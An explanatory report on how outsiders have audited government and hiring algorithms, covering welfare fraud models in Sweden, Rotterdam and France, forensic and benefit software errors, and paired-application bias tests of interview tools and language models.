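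The agency's other main defence was that disclosure helps people cheat, an argument that welfare authorities in many countries use. The argument has some merit for the details of a model, because if claims above a certain number of days trigger a check, a dishonest parent who knows the number can stay below it. It is much weaker for error rates. A parent can't use the fact that the model wrongly flags women more often to avoid detection, and the agency declined to explain how publishing results for such characteristics would help anyone do so. The agency also refused to repeat figures from its own annual reports, which suggests that it applied the argument without checking whether it fitted the request.

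Even where the argument holds, it is a reason not to publish the details but has little bearing on a confidential audit. The ISF worked with the data in 2018 without making the model public.

### The regulator's inquiry

IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened an inquiry on 19 June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse article as one reason for the inquiry. IMY asked the agency to describe any AI system it used to select parents for checks, list the personal data involved, and attach its data protection impact assessment if it had one. Unlike the reporters, IMY had a legal right to all the information it needed. The agency could mark parts of its answer as confidential but still had to supply them.

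The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine learning model but had stopped a little over a month earlier and had no plans to start again. Because the processing it had meant to examine was over, IMY closed the case on 18 November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU AI Act. It also said that it now receives absence data from employers and expects this data to be fairly accurate.

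The timing suggests that the inquiry contributed, but the agency did not give it as the reason. The body with the strongest right of access produced no finding about the model, and the public evidence of bias is still the 2017 data. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), IMY is now examining how the Swedish employment service uses AI to decide what help unemployed people get, and whether those people know about it.

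### How Rotterdam's model became public

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 it ranked them with a model built with the consulting firm Accenture, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. According to WIRED, which worked with the reporters on their investigation, the city suspended the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that some of its data could lead to biased results and that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

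Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. It contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city first released the code that trained the model, a list of the variables with their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse's *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* described the work at that stage as a partial audit. Rotterdam released the model file after about a year of negotiation, when it faced possible court action.

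Rotterdam refused to share the training data, for privacy reasons. Instead it sent a web page with a histogram of each variable. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains that the reporters opened the page's source and found the underlying data, with one row per person and no names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had released the data by mistake and asked the reporters to delete it. They kept it in a secure location for their analysis and planned to delete it after publication.

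So the most complete access in either investigation depended partly on an accident. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that six years passed between the model's launch and a full public account of it.

### Five hundred decision trees

Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine questions, such as whether they are a woman or how long they have lived at their address. A person's answers lead to an end point, or leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs. During training, the program builds 500 trees one at a time, each to correct the errors of those before it.

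To score a person x, the program adds the number from each tree to a starting value b and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score(x) = s(b + t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t₅₀₀(x))

Here t₁(x) is the number on the leaf the person reaches in the first tree, and s is the conversion function.

An auditor could read the effect of a characteristic directly from a hand-written formula that adds, say, two points for it, but not from this model's trees. If a tree's first question is about sex, women and men get different questions after it, so being a woman may raise one person's score and lower another's. In practice, an auditor has to run the model on many people and compare the results to learn how sex affects the scores.

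### The copy-and-change test

The reporters began with the 12,707 people in the training data and made two copies of the file. They set everyone's sex to male in one copy and to female in the other, left everything else as it was, and scored both. Each person then had two scores that could differ only because of sex. The average effect is

(1/n) × Σ [score(xᵢ as a woman) − score(xᵢ as a man)]

where n is 12,707 and the sum runs over everyone in the file. The reporters also counted how many people in each copy would be high risk, with the cut-off at the top 10% of scores in the original training data. They used the same method for the model's other variables, making more copies where a variable had more than two values.

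They also compared the real women and men in the file, and found that the women scored about 0.01 higher on average. In the copy-and-change test, where only sex changed, the difference was almost 0.02, so the real women's other characteristics must have been hiding part of the effect. Despite this small difference in scores, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to pass the cut-off in that test.

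Parents, by contrast, were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of 1.7, but setting everyone's number of children to one produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from characteristics associated with parenthood, such as having had a past relationship.

Language had a larger effect. About 20 of the variables concerned a person's languages or command of Dutch. People were 2.22 times as likely to pass the cut-off with all the proficiency variables set to poor as with all of them set to strong. The model had no variable for ethnicity, so the claim that it discriminated by ethnicity depends on treating language as a proxy for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights likewise regards selecting people as high risk because of their language as indirect discrimination by origin.

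The reporters then changed several characteristics together. They made everyone in one copy a migrant mother and everyone in another a single Dutch man. More than 26% of the people in the first copy passed the high-risk cut-off, more than five times as many as in the second. A profile of a mother with money problems was almost three times as likely to pass it as a profile of a man with the opposite characteristics. The reporters built the profiles partly from characteristics that they already knew raised the score, so these ratios compare extremes and do not measure the average gap between migrant mothers and Dutch men in Rotterdam.

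WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) followed one invented person through such a series of changes. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where higher numbers mean higher risk and anyone above 27,000 may face an investigation. Changing him to a woman adds 4,542 places. Two children then add 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The final rank is 28,717, high enough for an investigation. Because the trees combine characteristics, the number of places each change adds depends on the changes before it, and would differ in another order. The ranking is also approximate, since the reporters simulated it from the average and spread of scores that the city had given them.

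### What each material added

The reporters got all these results by feeding rows into the model file and reading the scores. They learned how trees work in general, but they did not need to inspect any of the 500 in the model. They mainly used the file to run as many queries as they wanted, so query access to the same model would have given the same answers.

Running this test through a connection to the live system would have meant requesting about 8 million scores, for two copies of 12,707 people for each of 315 variables, although the reporters tested some related variables together. The access would also have had to last, but Rotterdam retrained the model every year and had stopped using it before releasing the file, so a live connection would have been useless by then. With a copy, the reporters could test the retired model, and they built a public web page where readers could try it.

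Testing a model through queries also requires realistic inputs. Someone who invents claimants by hand has to choose values for 315 variables, and the model may give strange scores to combinations that no real person has. The training inputs supplied realistic combinations. To check their results, the reporters also generated artificial people with similar characteristics. The copy-and-change test again showed that being a woman raised the score, but the plain comparison of women and men reversed, with men slightly more likely to be rated high risk. Imperfect inputs can therefore change the result of a group comparison without changing the direction of a single attribute's effect. Even the gaps between groups of real people in the training file may not match those among Rotterdam's 30,000 recipients.

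The inputs also showed, without the model, that people under 27 were underrepresented. They made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative file of this size would have held about 880 of them, but this one held 52. The city's evaluation found that age was the most important variable, nearly three times as important as the next. The model gave younger people higher scores, though what it had learned about people under 27 came from only those 52 cases. Finding the shortfall required only a count of ages and a public statistic, and the histogram that Rotterdam had intended to release would probably have been enough.

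The code was more useful for testing the model properly than for judging it. Many variables depend on one another. For example, a person with two children must also be marked as a parent. The reporters found more than 130 such rules by reading the code and examining the training data, and used them to avoid creating test profiles of people who could not exist. The code also contained a script, not mentioned in the handbook, to check whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had never run the script, so an outsider who read only the code might have wrongly assumed that the city used it. The city had run similar tests, however, and found that some groups were over-represented.

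Some design choices would have been hard to notice from scores alone. The model recorded a caseworker's general comment as 1 if there was any text and 0 if there was none, so "shows desire to achieve results" was recorded the same way as a comment with the opposite meaning. Someone querying the model could learn that the field accepts only 0 or 1, but would need the variable descriptions or the code to know what a 1 meant. Caseworkers could not have learned from their manual that the model used their notes. Of the 315 variables, 54 were caseworkers' subjective judgements.

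Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty International argues that using a discriminatory variable to select people is discrimination, whether or not it raises anyone's score. An auditor who accepts this can object on the basis of the list of variables alone, but would need to run the model to learn how many people the variable affects. Dutch law was unsettled on this point because it gives officials wide latitude in fighting welfare fraud, and courts were still reviewing the matter in 2023.

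The city's documents were the only evidence about accuracy. According to its evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who looked at the city's performance curve for the reporters, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right. Random checks found violations in about 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would mean finding them in about 32%. That is better than chance, but poor for a system that exposes people to home visits. The reporters could not check either assessment.

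Official descriptions were less reliable where the reporters could check them. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, lists age among the information the algorithm does not process, but age was its most important variable.

### The missing labels

The reporters could not calculate error rates by group because the rows they had found did not include the labels, and the city declined to say how often investigators had found violations in each group. The model gave higher scores to people with poor Dutch, but the reporters could not determine whether those people broke the rules more often. Lighthouse acknowledges that a model designed to find risky groups will give some groups higher scores.

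The labels alone would not have solved this, because the reporters did not know how each person in the training data had been chosen. Rotterdam had used several methods, including random draws, anonymous tips, and checks on whole categories such as all the men in one postcode. About half of the people in the data had a violation on record, compared with 21% in the random checks. If most of the women had come from tips and most of the men from random draws, women would appear to cheat more even if they did not.

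They would have needed two more columns in the file, one with the label and one showing who had been selected at random. They could then have repeated the Swedish analysis and used the model to look for what caused any gap. Even then, the results would probably have made the model look better than it was, because it was trained on the same people. A fairer test would use random investigations from a later year.

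## Which findings depended on reading source code?

Rotterdam kept its training code and its trained model in separate files, whereas in many simpler scoring systems the code includes the model.

The French family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), has used a scoring system since 2010 to decide which benefit recipients to check. The system now covers more than 13 million households, with about 32 million people, and updates their scores every month. A high score can lead to the agency's most intrusive type of check, in which an inspector may visit unannounced, question the neighbours and go through bank records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*, nearly seven in ten of these investigations start from a score.

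### How the French code became public

Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes the first attempt to get the code, in 2021. CNAF sent it but hid the names of the variables, and an appeal failed. Without the names, Lighthouse could not tell whether disabled people scored higher, so it put the investigation aside.

The following year the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net also asked CNAF for documents on the algorithm. The dispute went to CADA, the French commission on access to administrative documents. According to a later court application by Amnesty International (2024) and other organisations, CNAF told the commission that the system looked for situations likely to lead to overpayments. In December 2022 CADA concluded that CNAF should release the older versions of the code. It let the agency withhold the version in use because the system could also reveal fraud,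 which brought it under an exemption in the access law.

CNAF then gave unredacted code for two older models to La Quadrature and the newspaper Le Monde, which worked with Lighthouse. The first model ran from 2010 to 2014. Lighthouse dates the second to 2014–2020, while La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* gives its end date as 2018. Le Monde also received the current model's code, again with variable names hidden, except for ten that CNAF may have left visible by accident.

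### From a household's details to a score

All three models are logistic regressions. The 2014 model has 33 variables, including income, the children's ages and the number of recent emails to the agency. Each variable has a few possible values, and each value has a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The program adds up the coefficients that apply to a household and converts the raw total to a score between 0 and 1:

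score = 1 / (1 + e^(−raw total))

A raw total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Once the reporters had the coefficients and the names, they could score any hypothetical household.

Lighthouse could also find patterns that a claimant would be unlikely to guess. The score falls if a person emailed the agency within the past two months, rises if the last email was three or four months ago, and falls again at five months. Lighthouse used 0.6 as an approximate cut-off for a high score because 89% of the people the model flagged scored at least that high. The email variable alone could raise someone's score from 0.52 to above the cut-off, which corresponds to an increase in the raw total from 0.08 to 0.41.

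The formula CNAF introduced in January 2026 works in a similar way, and its code is public. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief of 30 January 2026, gives odds ratios for many of the formula's variables. An odds ratio is the number by which a characteristic multiplies the odds, which are the score divided by one minus the score. It equals e raised to the power of the coefficient.

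This example compares two invented households with one child each. In household A, the parents have separated, and the parent who has the child earns about the minimum wage. In household B, the parents live together and earn twice the minimum wage. The example assumes that B's benefits have a neutral ratio of 1.0 and that the households are alike in everything else the formula uses.

| | Household A | Odds ratio | Household B | Odds ratio |
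|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child maintenance | Could be payable | 1.9 | Not applicable | 1.0 |
| Activity bonus (a benefit for low-paid workers) | €200 a month | 1.9 | None | 1.0 |
| All benefits together | €500 a month | 1.5 | €150 a month | 1.0 |
| Income | About the minimum wage | 1.1 | Twice the minimum wage | 0.5 |
| Product | | 5.96 | | 0.50 |

Household A's odds are about 12 times household B's (5.96/0.50). The brief rounds the ratios to one decimal place, so the true figure could be from about 9 to 15. If B's score is 0.20, its odds are 0.25, so A's odds are 2.98 and A's score is 0.75. If B's score is only 0.05, A's is 0.39. The same four differences can therefore put one family well above 0.6 and leave another well below it, depending on the rest of the file.

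This calculation covers only one of the formula's two parts. Since March 2025 the agency has filled in many income declarations with data from employers, which makes errors less likely, so CNAF built a second model for the months since then. The first model has 17 variables and the second has 11, according to CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the minutes of its ethics committee. Until March 2027 a household's score is an average of the two models' results, weighted by how many of the past 24 months each covers.

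### What the formula left unknown

Lighthouse compared types of household by fixing a few characteristics and varying the rest. A family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33, and a disability benefit recipient with a job averaged 0.66. These averages do not describe real families. For each type, the reporters found the lowest possible raw total, a, and the highest, b, and took the average height of the curve between them:

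average score = [ln(1 + e^b) − ln(1 + e^a)] / (b − a)

This method gives equal weight to every raw total between the extremes, although real households may cluster near one end. Over the model's whole range, from −12.89 to 9.83, it gives an average of 0.43. The gap between 0.33 and 0.66 is good evidence that the formula treats the two types differently, but it doesn't show that most disabled workers in France score above 0.6. To show that, the reporters would have needed to know which combinations of characteristics are common in the population. For example, having a teenager raises the score, but parents of teenagers are usually over 34, and being over 34 lowers it.

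A score alone does not determine who gets checked, because local offices draw up their own lists and the effective cut-off varies between them. CNAF later gave the court a table showing what happened to people in the 12 months after the agency scored them. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* of December 2025, officials checked 28% of those with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and 63% of those above 0.9. The table combines several kinds of checks, so it probably understates how strongly the score influences who gets the intrusive ones.

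The scoring code doesn't show what the model was trained to predict either. A training manual obtained by Le Monde showed that CNAF had trained it to find large overpayments, whether or not the claimant intended fraud. Even with the manual, the threshold is unclear. Lighthouse understood it as €600 or more a month for at least six months, whereas CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) describes the new model's target as more than €600 over six months. The smallest overpayment that counts is €3,600 in total on the first reading and just over €600 on the second.

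The reporters had only totals from which to judge the model's accuracy. CNAF had opened more than 700,000 investigations based on scores since 2019, and 35% of them ended with the household repaying money. In 17%, the agency owed the household money. In random checks from 2016 and 2017, about 15% of recipients owed money. The years differ, but the model seems to find overpayments more than twice as often as random selection would.

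CNAF did not release those results by group, so nobody outside the agency could calculate error rates for single parents or disabled people. It has better data for this than most agencies because it trains its models on an annual survey of randomly chosen households. That should make the Swedish analysis possible without CNAF releasing any more code. Its director confirmed to Le Monde in 2023 that CNAF had never audited any of its models for bias.

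### The agency's own count

In October 2025 CNAF's statistics department prepared a study for the ethics committee, whose members include some of the organisations suing CNAF. The study compared the make-up of three groups: all recipients in 2024, the 5% of households with the highest scores under the model then in use, and the households that CNAF checked that year because of their scores. La Quadrature's December brief reports the figures.

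From a group's share of recipients, s, and its share of checks, c, one can work out how much likelier its members were to be checked than everyone else:

relative rate = (c / s) / ((1 − c) / (1 − s))

The total number of checks cancels out. The last column below applies this formula to the published percentages.

| Group | Share of recipients | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks | Relative rate of checks |
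|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients of RSA, the minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% | 7.0 |
| Single-parent households | 16% | 43% | 49% | 5.0 |
| Households of one foreign adult | 8% | 21% | 23% | 3.4 |
| Households whose main claimant is unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% | 2.5 |

The code could not have supplied these numbers, and reading it could have misled an auditor about nationality. CNAF excluded sex and nationality when it built the 2025 models, so neither variable appears in the public code. According to the minutes, the exclusion was meant to support the claim that there is no direct discrimination. But the study also covered those models, and La Quadrature reports that some foreign households, including couples in which both partners are foreign, are over-represented among the highest scores. A single father would get the same score as a single mother in the same position, but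 single mothers head 14% of recipient households and single fathers 1%.

The study measured selection but did not measure wrongful selection. CNAF's explanation is that single parents often receive benefits that have complicated rules and produce more errors. A separate paper CNAF gave the committee showed a much higher risk of overpayment among single-parent families. If that is right, the two sides may be repeating the COMPAS dispute, except that only CNAF has the outcome records.

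### The 2026 release and the court case

On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of its new model, including the variables, their coefficients and the way the program combines them. It presented the release as part of an ethical approach that also included limits on data use and advice from the committee. CNAF's press pack, *Mise en œuvre du modèle datamining données entrantes 2026 (DMDE)*, gives the aim as combining effective checks with transparency and ethics.

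This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that releasing current code would help people cheat. Most of the listed variables describe circumstances such as income, children and benefits received, which a claimant can't easily change just to lower a score. Five days after the release, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its code in court. La Quadrature then asked for the previous model, which had produced most of the checks in dispute, and had received no answer when it filed its January brief.

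The case is before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Fifteen organisations brought it in October 2024 to stop the scoring, and ten more had joined by January 2026. La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a public hearing that spring.

The organisations' two discrimination claims rest on different materials. For direct discrimination, they rely on the formula, in which a protected characteristic such as family situation has an odds ratio above 1. The list of variables and coefficients is enough to check this. For indirect discrimination, they rely on CNAF's internal study, because this claim concerns what happens to real groups. CNAF replies that it needs the family details to calculate benefits, which explains why it holds the data but not why it uses them to choose whom to inspect. It has also called its own study unreliable, but this objection is weak because the study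 covered all recipients.

Under French law, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must show an objective justification. CNAF argues that this rule applies only when identified victims sue. In October 2025 the Défenseure des droits, the French ombudsperson for rights, advised the court that CNAF had not shown an absence of indirect discrimination.

### A DNA program that left out evidence

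The French code revealed a policy that CNAF had chosen. In other cases, reading a program's source code has exposed undisclosed or unintended behaviour.

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret samples containing DNA from several people. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a given suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. It calculates a separate ratio for each of several places on the genome and multiplies them together.

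Defence lawyers doubted the method long before they saw the program's source code. In 2015 a Brooklyn judge, Mark Dwyer, excluded the program's results from a case because scientists had not generally accepted the method. But the lawyers could not check whether the program followed the method the laboratory had described, because the laboratory refused to let their experts read the code.

In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show the source code to the defence in another case. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, found an undisclosed function that dropped a place from the calculation when the combination of DNA variants detected there was very common in the population. Dropping a place has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. If the ratios at the other places multiply to 40, and one place has a ratio of 0.2 because the suspect's DNA fits badly there, dropping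 that place raises the result a jury would hear from 8 to 40.

Caproni lifted the confidentiality order in 2017 at ProPublica's request. Once the code was public, *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews et al., 2019) found that the function affected 104 of 439 samples (23.7%) from the laboratory's own validation study. It tended to make people whose DNA was not in a sample look more like contributors. By then the laboratory had used the program in more than 1,300 criminal cases.

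Nobody could have spotted this from the reported results, because a likelihood ratio of 40 looks no stranger than one of 8. An expert with query access and the published method might have found it by writing an independent version of the program, running the validation samples through both, and noticing that many results differed. Working out why would have taken much longer than reading the function, and the expert might have first suspected an error in the new version.

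### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, should receive. That year the state had nurses fill in a questionnaire instead, and an algorithm sorted each person into a category with a set number of hours. Some people lost much of their care although their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The cuts made people suspicious, but nurses could not explain them because they had only the questionnaire and the result.

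Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court and obtained details of the algorithm. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that the litigation revealed two errors. The company that programmed the system had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems, and the company had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error, for which the company's president accepted responsibility, changed the results for hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours of care.

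It is less clear than in the DNA case that finding these errors required the source code. The algorithm was a set of sorting rules with a written specification, so someone with that specification, one client's questionnaire and that client's result could have redone the calculation by hand and seen that the answers did not match. Many of the cuts happened because the rules, working as designed, gave people less care. A state judge blocked the system in 2018 because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change, a ruling that did not depend on errors in the program.

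### Faults found without the code

A serious fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme could be found with little access to the system. From 2016 the government used automated data matching to look for people who had understated their earnings while on benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the system divided that total by 26.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this evenly at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system flags hidden earnings in the 13 fortnights when they claimed benefits. The method works for people with steady incomes but fails for many who move in and out of work, which is when people tend to need benefits.

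A recipient could discover the income averaging with a debt letter, some payslips and a calculator. The code would only have confirmed that the program divided by 26, as its designers intended. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. Establishing what officials had known required documents and testimony, which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, had the power to compel. It reported in 2023 that the department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis.

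Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for public transparency, found a fault in a government program without seeing its source code. The program, BOSCO, decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had built an online calculator to help people apply, and heard that BOSCO was refusing some who were eligible. It asked the government for the program's specification, test results and source code, and received only the first two. In 2019, Civio reported that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting some applicants, including certain pensioners. Civio could check the program's answers against the eligibility rules because those rules were public law.

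Civio kept asking for the code. Two lower courts refused access, accepting the government's security and intellectual property arguments. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to grant access, holding that citizens have a right to know how a program works when it decides on a social benefit. The specification describes what the program should do, and the test results cover only the cases someone thought to test. With the code, Civio can also look for refusals nobody has complained about.

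## What have test applications shown about hiring filters?

Civio could check BOSCO's answers against public eligibility rules, but nobody can look up the right score for a résumé. Outsiders who test hiring software therefore usually submit two applications that differ in only one feature, such as the name, and compare the scores. The reporters in Rotterdam used the same idea when they copied a file of claimants and changed everyone's sex.

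The method comes from field experiments on human employers. Researchers sent out pairs of trained testers with matching qualifications, and later sent invented written applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two well-known experiments with written applications. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that applications in Boston and Chicago with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of about two percentage points after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

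Software is easier to test than an employer, because it returns results in seconds and an auditor can submit the same application many times. In the tests described below, some auditors examined products that employers buy, while others examined base models, the general-purpose language models on which a vendor might build a product. Anyone can pay to query a base model, but a vendor adds its own instructions and scoring rules, so a product may behave differently from the model inside it.

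### Interview software

MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* describes a 2021 test of two products, Curious Thing and MyInterview. The reporters signed up as an employer, posted an invented job for an office administrator and researcher, and chose the traits of their ideal candidate. One of the reporters, Hilke Schellmann, then applied for the job.

In an ordinary phone interview with Curious Thing, Schellmann scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then retook the interview twice, answering every question by reading aloud from a Wikipedia entry in German, and the software gave her 6 out of 9 for English both times. MyInterview rated her German reading a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply.

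One applicant was enough for this finding, because someone speaking German should not score 6 out of 9 on a measure of English. The test does not show how often the software misjudges people who answer in English. Curious Thing's chief technology officer replied that nobody had previously tested the system in German. In a later interview with Welcome to the Jungle (*Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI*), Schellmann described another tool that gave her a fairly high score although she had answered every question with "I love teamwork".

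The scores alone did not explain what had gone wrong, but MyInterview also gives employers a transcript, which showed that the software had turned Schellmann's German into meaningless English. A psychologist working with the company said that the algorithm had taken personality traits from her voice instead of the content of her answers. The reporters could see the transcript and the scores only because they controlled the employer's account as well as the applicant's. Job seekers can submit any answers they like but usually learn only whether the employer wants to continue.

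Bayerischer Rundfunk, the public broadcaster in Bavaria, tested a video product from the Munich company Retorio in the same year. According to the broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the team made several hundred clips and changed one factor at a time. In some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style but in different outfits. In others, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. The second method gives tighter control because an edited clip preserves every word and facial expression, which an actress cannot repeat exactly.

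Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reported that glasses lowered the actress's conscientiousness score and a headscarf greatly lowered her neuroticism score. Adding a bookshelf behind an Asian test subject made him seem much more conscientious. When the team darkened a Black woman's video, the software rated her less agreeable and more neurotic. Changing the sound had little effect, although the product was supposed to analyse voices too.

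Retorio conceded the finding but defended it as normal, answering that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". Its co-founder also told MIT Technology Review that the product assists human recruiters and is not an automatic filter. This defence could not be tested with the clips because it depends on how much weight recruiters give the scores.

### Personality scores from résumés

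Schellmann also belonged to the team behind the most thorough of these product tests. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined Crystal and Humantic AI, which predict a candidate's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Both products score candidates on four traits, including dominance and steadiness, and Humantic AI adds five more. The team tested whether the scores stayed the same when nothing relevant to the job had changed, and did not focus on race or sex.

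The team recruited 94 graduate students, 89 of whom supplied résumés, and submitted several versions of each person's material. It compared the versions' scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the candidates in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The team took 0.90 as the bare minimum correlation for tests used to make decisions about individuals, following a standard textbook on psychological measurement.

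| What changed | Product | Rank correlation, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| PDF or plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PDF or Word file | Humantic AI | 0.98 to nearly 1 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Résumé without a LinkedIn link, or LinkedIn profile (27 people) | Humantic AI | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
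| Same résumé, 31 days later | Humantic AI | 0.96 to nearly 1 |

A résumé and a LinkedIn profile contain different information, so their scores should differ somewhat. But both companies let employers rank a candidate scored from one against a candidate scored from the other, which makes sense only if the two sources give similar results. The effect of file format is clearer evidence of inconsistency. When Crystal read a PDF instead of plain text, two people's steadiness scores rose from about 30 to about 60, and two other people's scores roughly halved. These changes largely cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only averages would have missed them.

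Rhea and colleagues also noticed that Humantic AI often gave a résumé containing a LinkedIn link exactly the same personality profile as the LinkedIn page. To find out why, they submitted a document with a link and an email address, followed by a PDF that was blank except for that email address. The PDF received the same profile. The software had evidently stored a connection between the address and the LinkedIn page. The connection also worked in the other direction, since a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" changed the score for the LinkedIn profile.

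A well-chosen sequence of queries was enough to reveal this, though reading the source code might have revealed it sooner. The queries also exposed a problem for paired testing, which assumes that one application does not affect the score of the next. The team had to remove names, email addresses and other identifiers from later résumés to keep the versions from affecting each other's scores.

### How many applications a test needs

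An auditor who wants to compare selection rates needs many more applications than Schellmann did, because small differences can arise by chance. Suppose a filter selects 12.5% of applications with white names and 10% of equivalent applications with Black names. The second rate is four fifths of the first, which is the limit that US agencies use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The number of applications needed in each group is approximately

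n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power). With rates of 10% and 12.5%,

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1094) / 0.000625 ≈ 2,500

The auditor needs about 2,500 applications per group, or 5,000 in all. With only 1,000 per group, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 42%. Smaller gaps require many more applications. If the rates were 11.25% and 12.5%, the auditor would need about 10,500 per group.

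Testing many products or models also raises the number of applications needed, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 14 models, detecting the original gap then takes about 4,500 applications per group.

Matched pairs can reduce these numbers considerably. The formula above treats the two groups as unrelated, but a filter will usually give both members of a pair the same answer, and only the pairs with different answers provide evidence of a gap. If d is the share of pairs with different answers,

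number of pairs ≈ 7.84 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In one of the tests by Gao and colleagues, 5.8% of the pairs received different answers. At that rate, an auditor would need only about 720 pairs to detect a gap of 2.5 percentage points.

Sending many test applications does not help if they use too few names or résumés. A single name may suggest an age or social class as well as a race, and repeating that name would not separate these associations. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) therefore used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

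### Tests of base models

In 2024 Bloomberg put invented names on equally qualified résumés and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rank them 1,000 times for a financial analyst job at a real company. According to The Business of Fashion, résumés with names distinctive of Black Americans were the least likely to rank first, while those with names associated with Asian women and white men typically did better. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg describing the disparities as large enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination.

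The pattern depended on the job. ZDNET reported that for a human resources role, GPT-3.5 was nearly twice as likely to rank a name distinctive of Hispanic women first as a name from any of the male groups. In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post on an interview-practice company's blog, Lerner disputed whether the racial differences were statistically significant. With only a thousand rankings, that is a reasonable question for the smaller gaps. Other researchers can check because Bloomberg published its data and code in a repository, *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024).

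Some products search for suitable résumés instead of asking a chatbot to assess them. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* explains how Wilson and Caliskan tested three language models on this kind of search. They used a job description as the query and ranked résumés by their similarity to it. According to Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the models preferred résumés with white-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of the tests.

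More recent tests of chatbots often find the opposite. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models from 2023 to 2026 whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen. They tested each model on about 24,000 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a white name and the other a Black name. GPT-3.5 accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs in favour of white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models.

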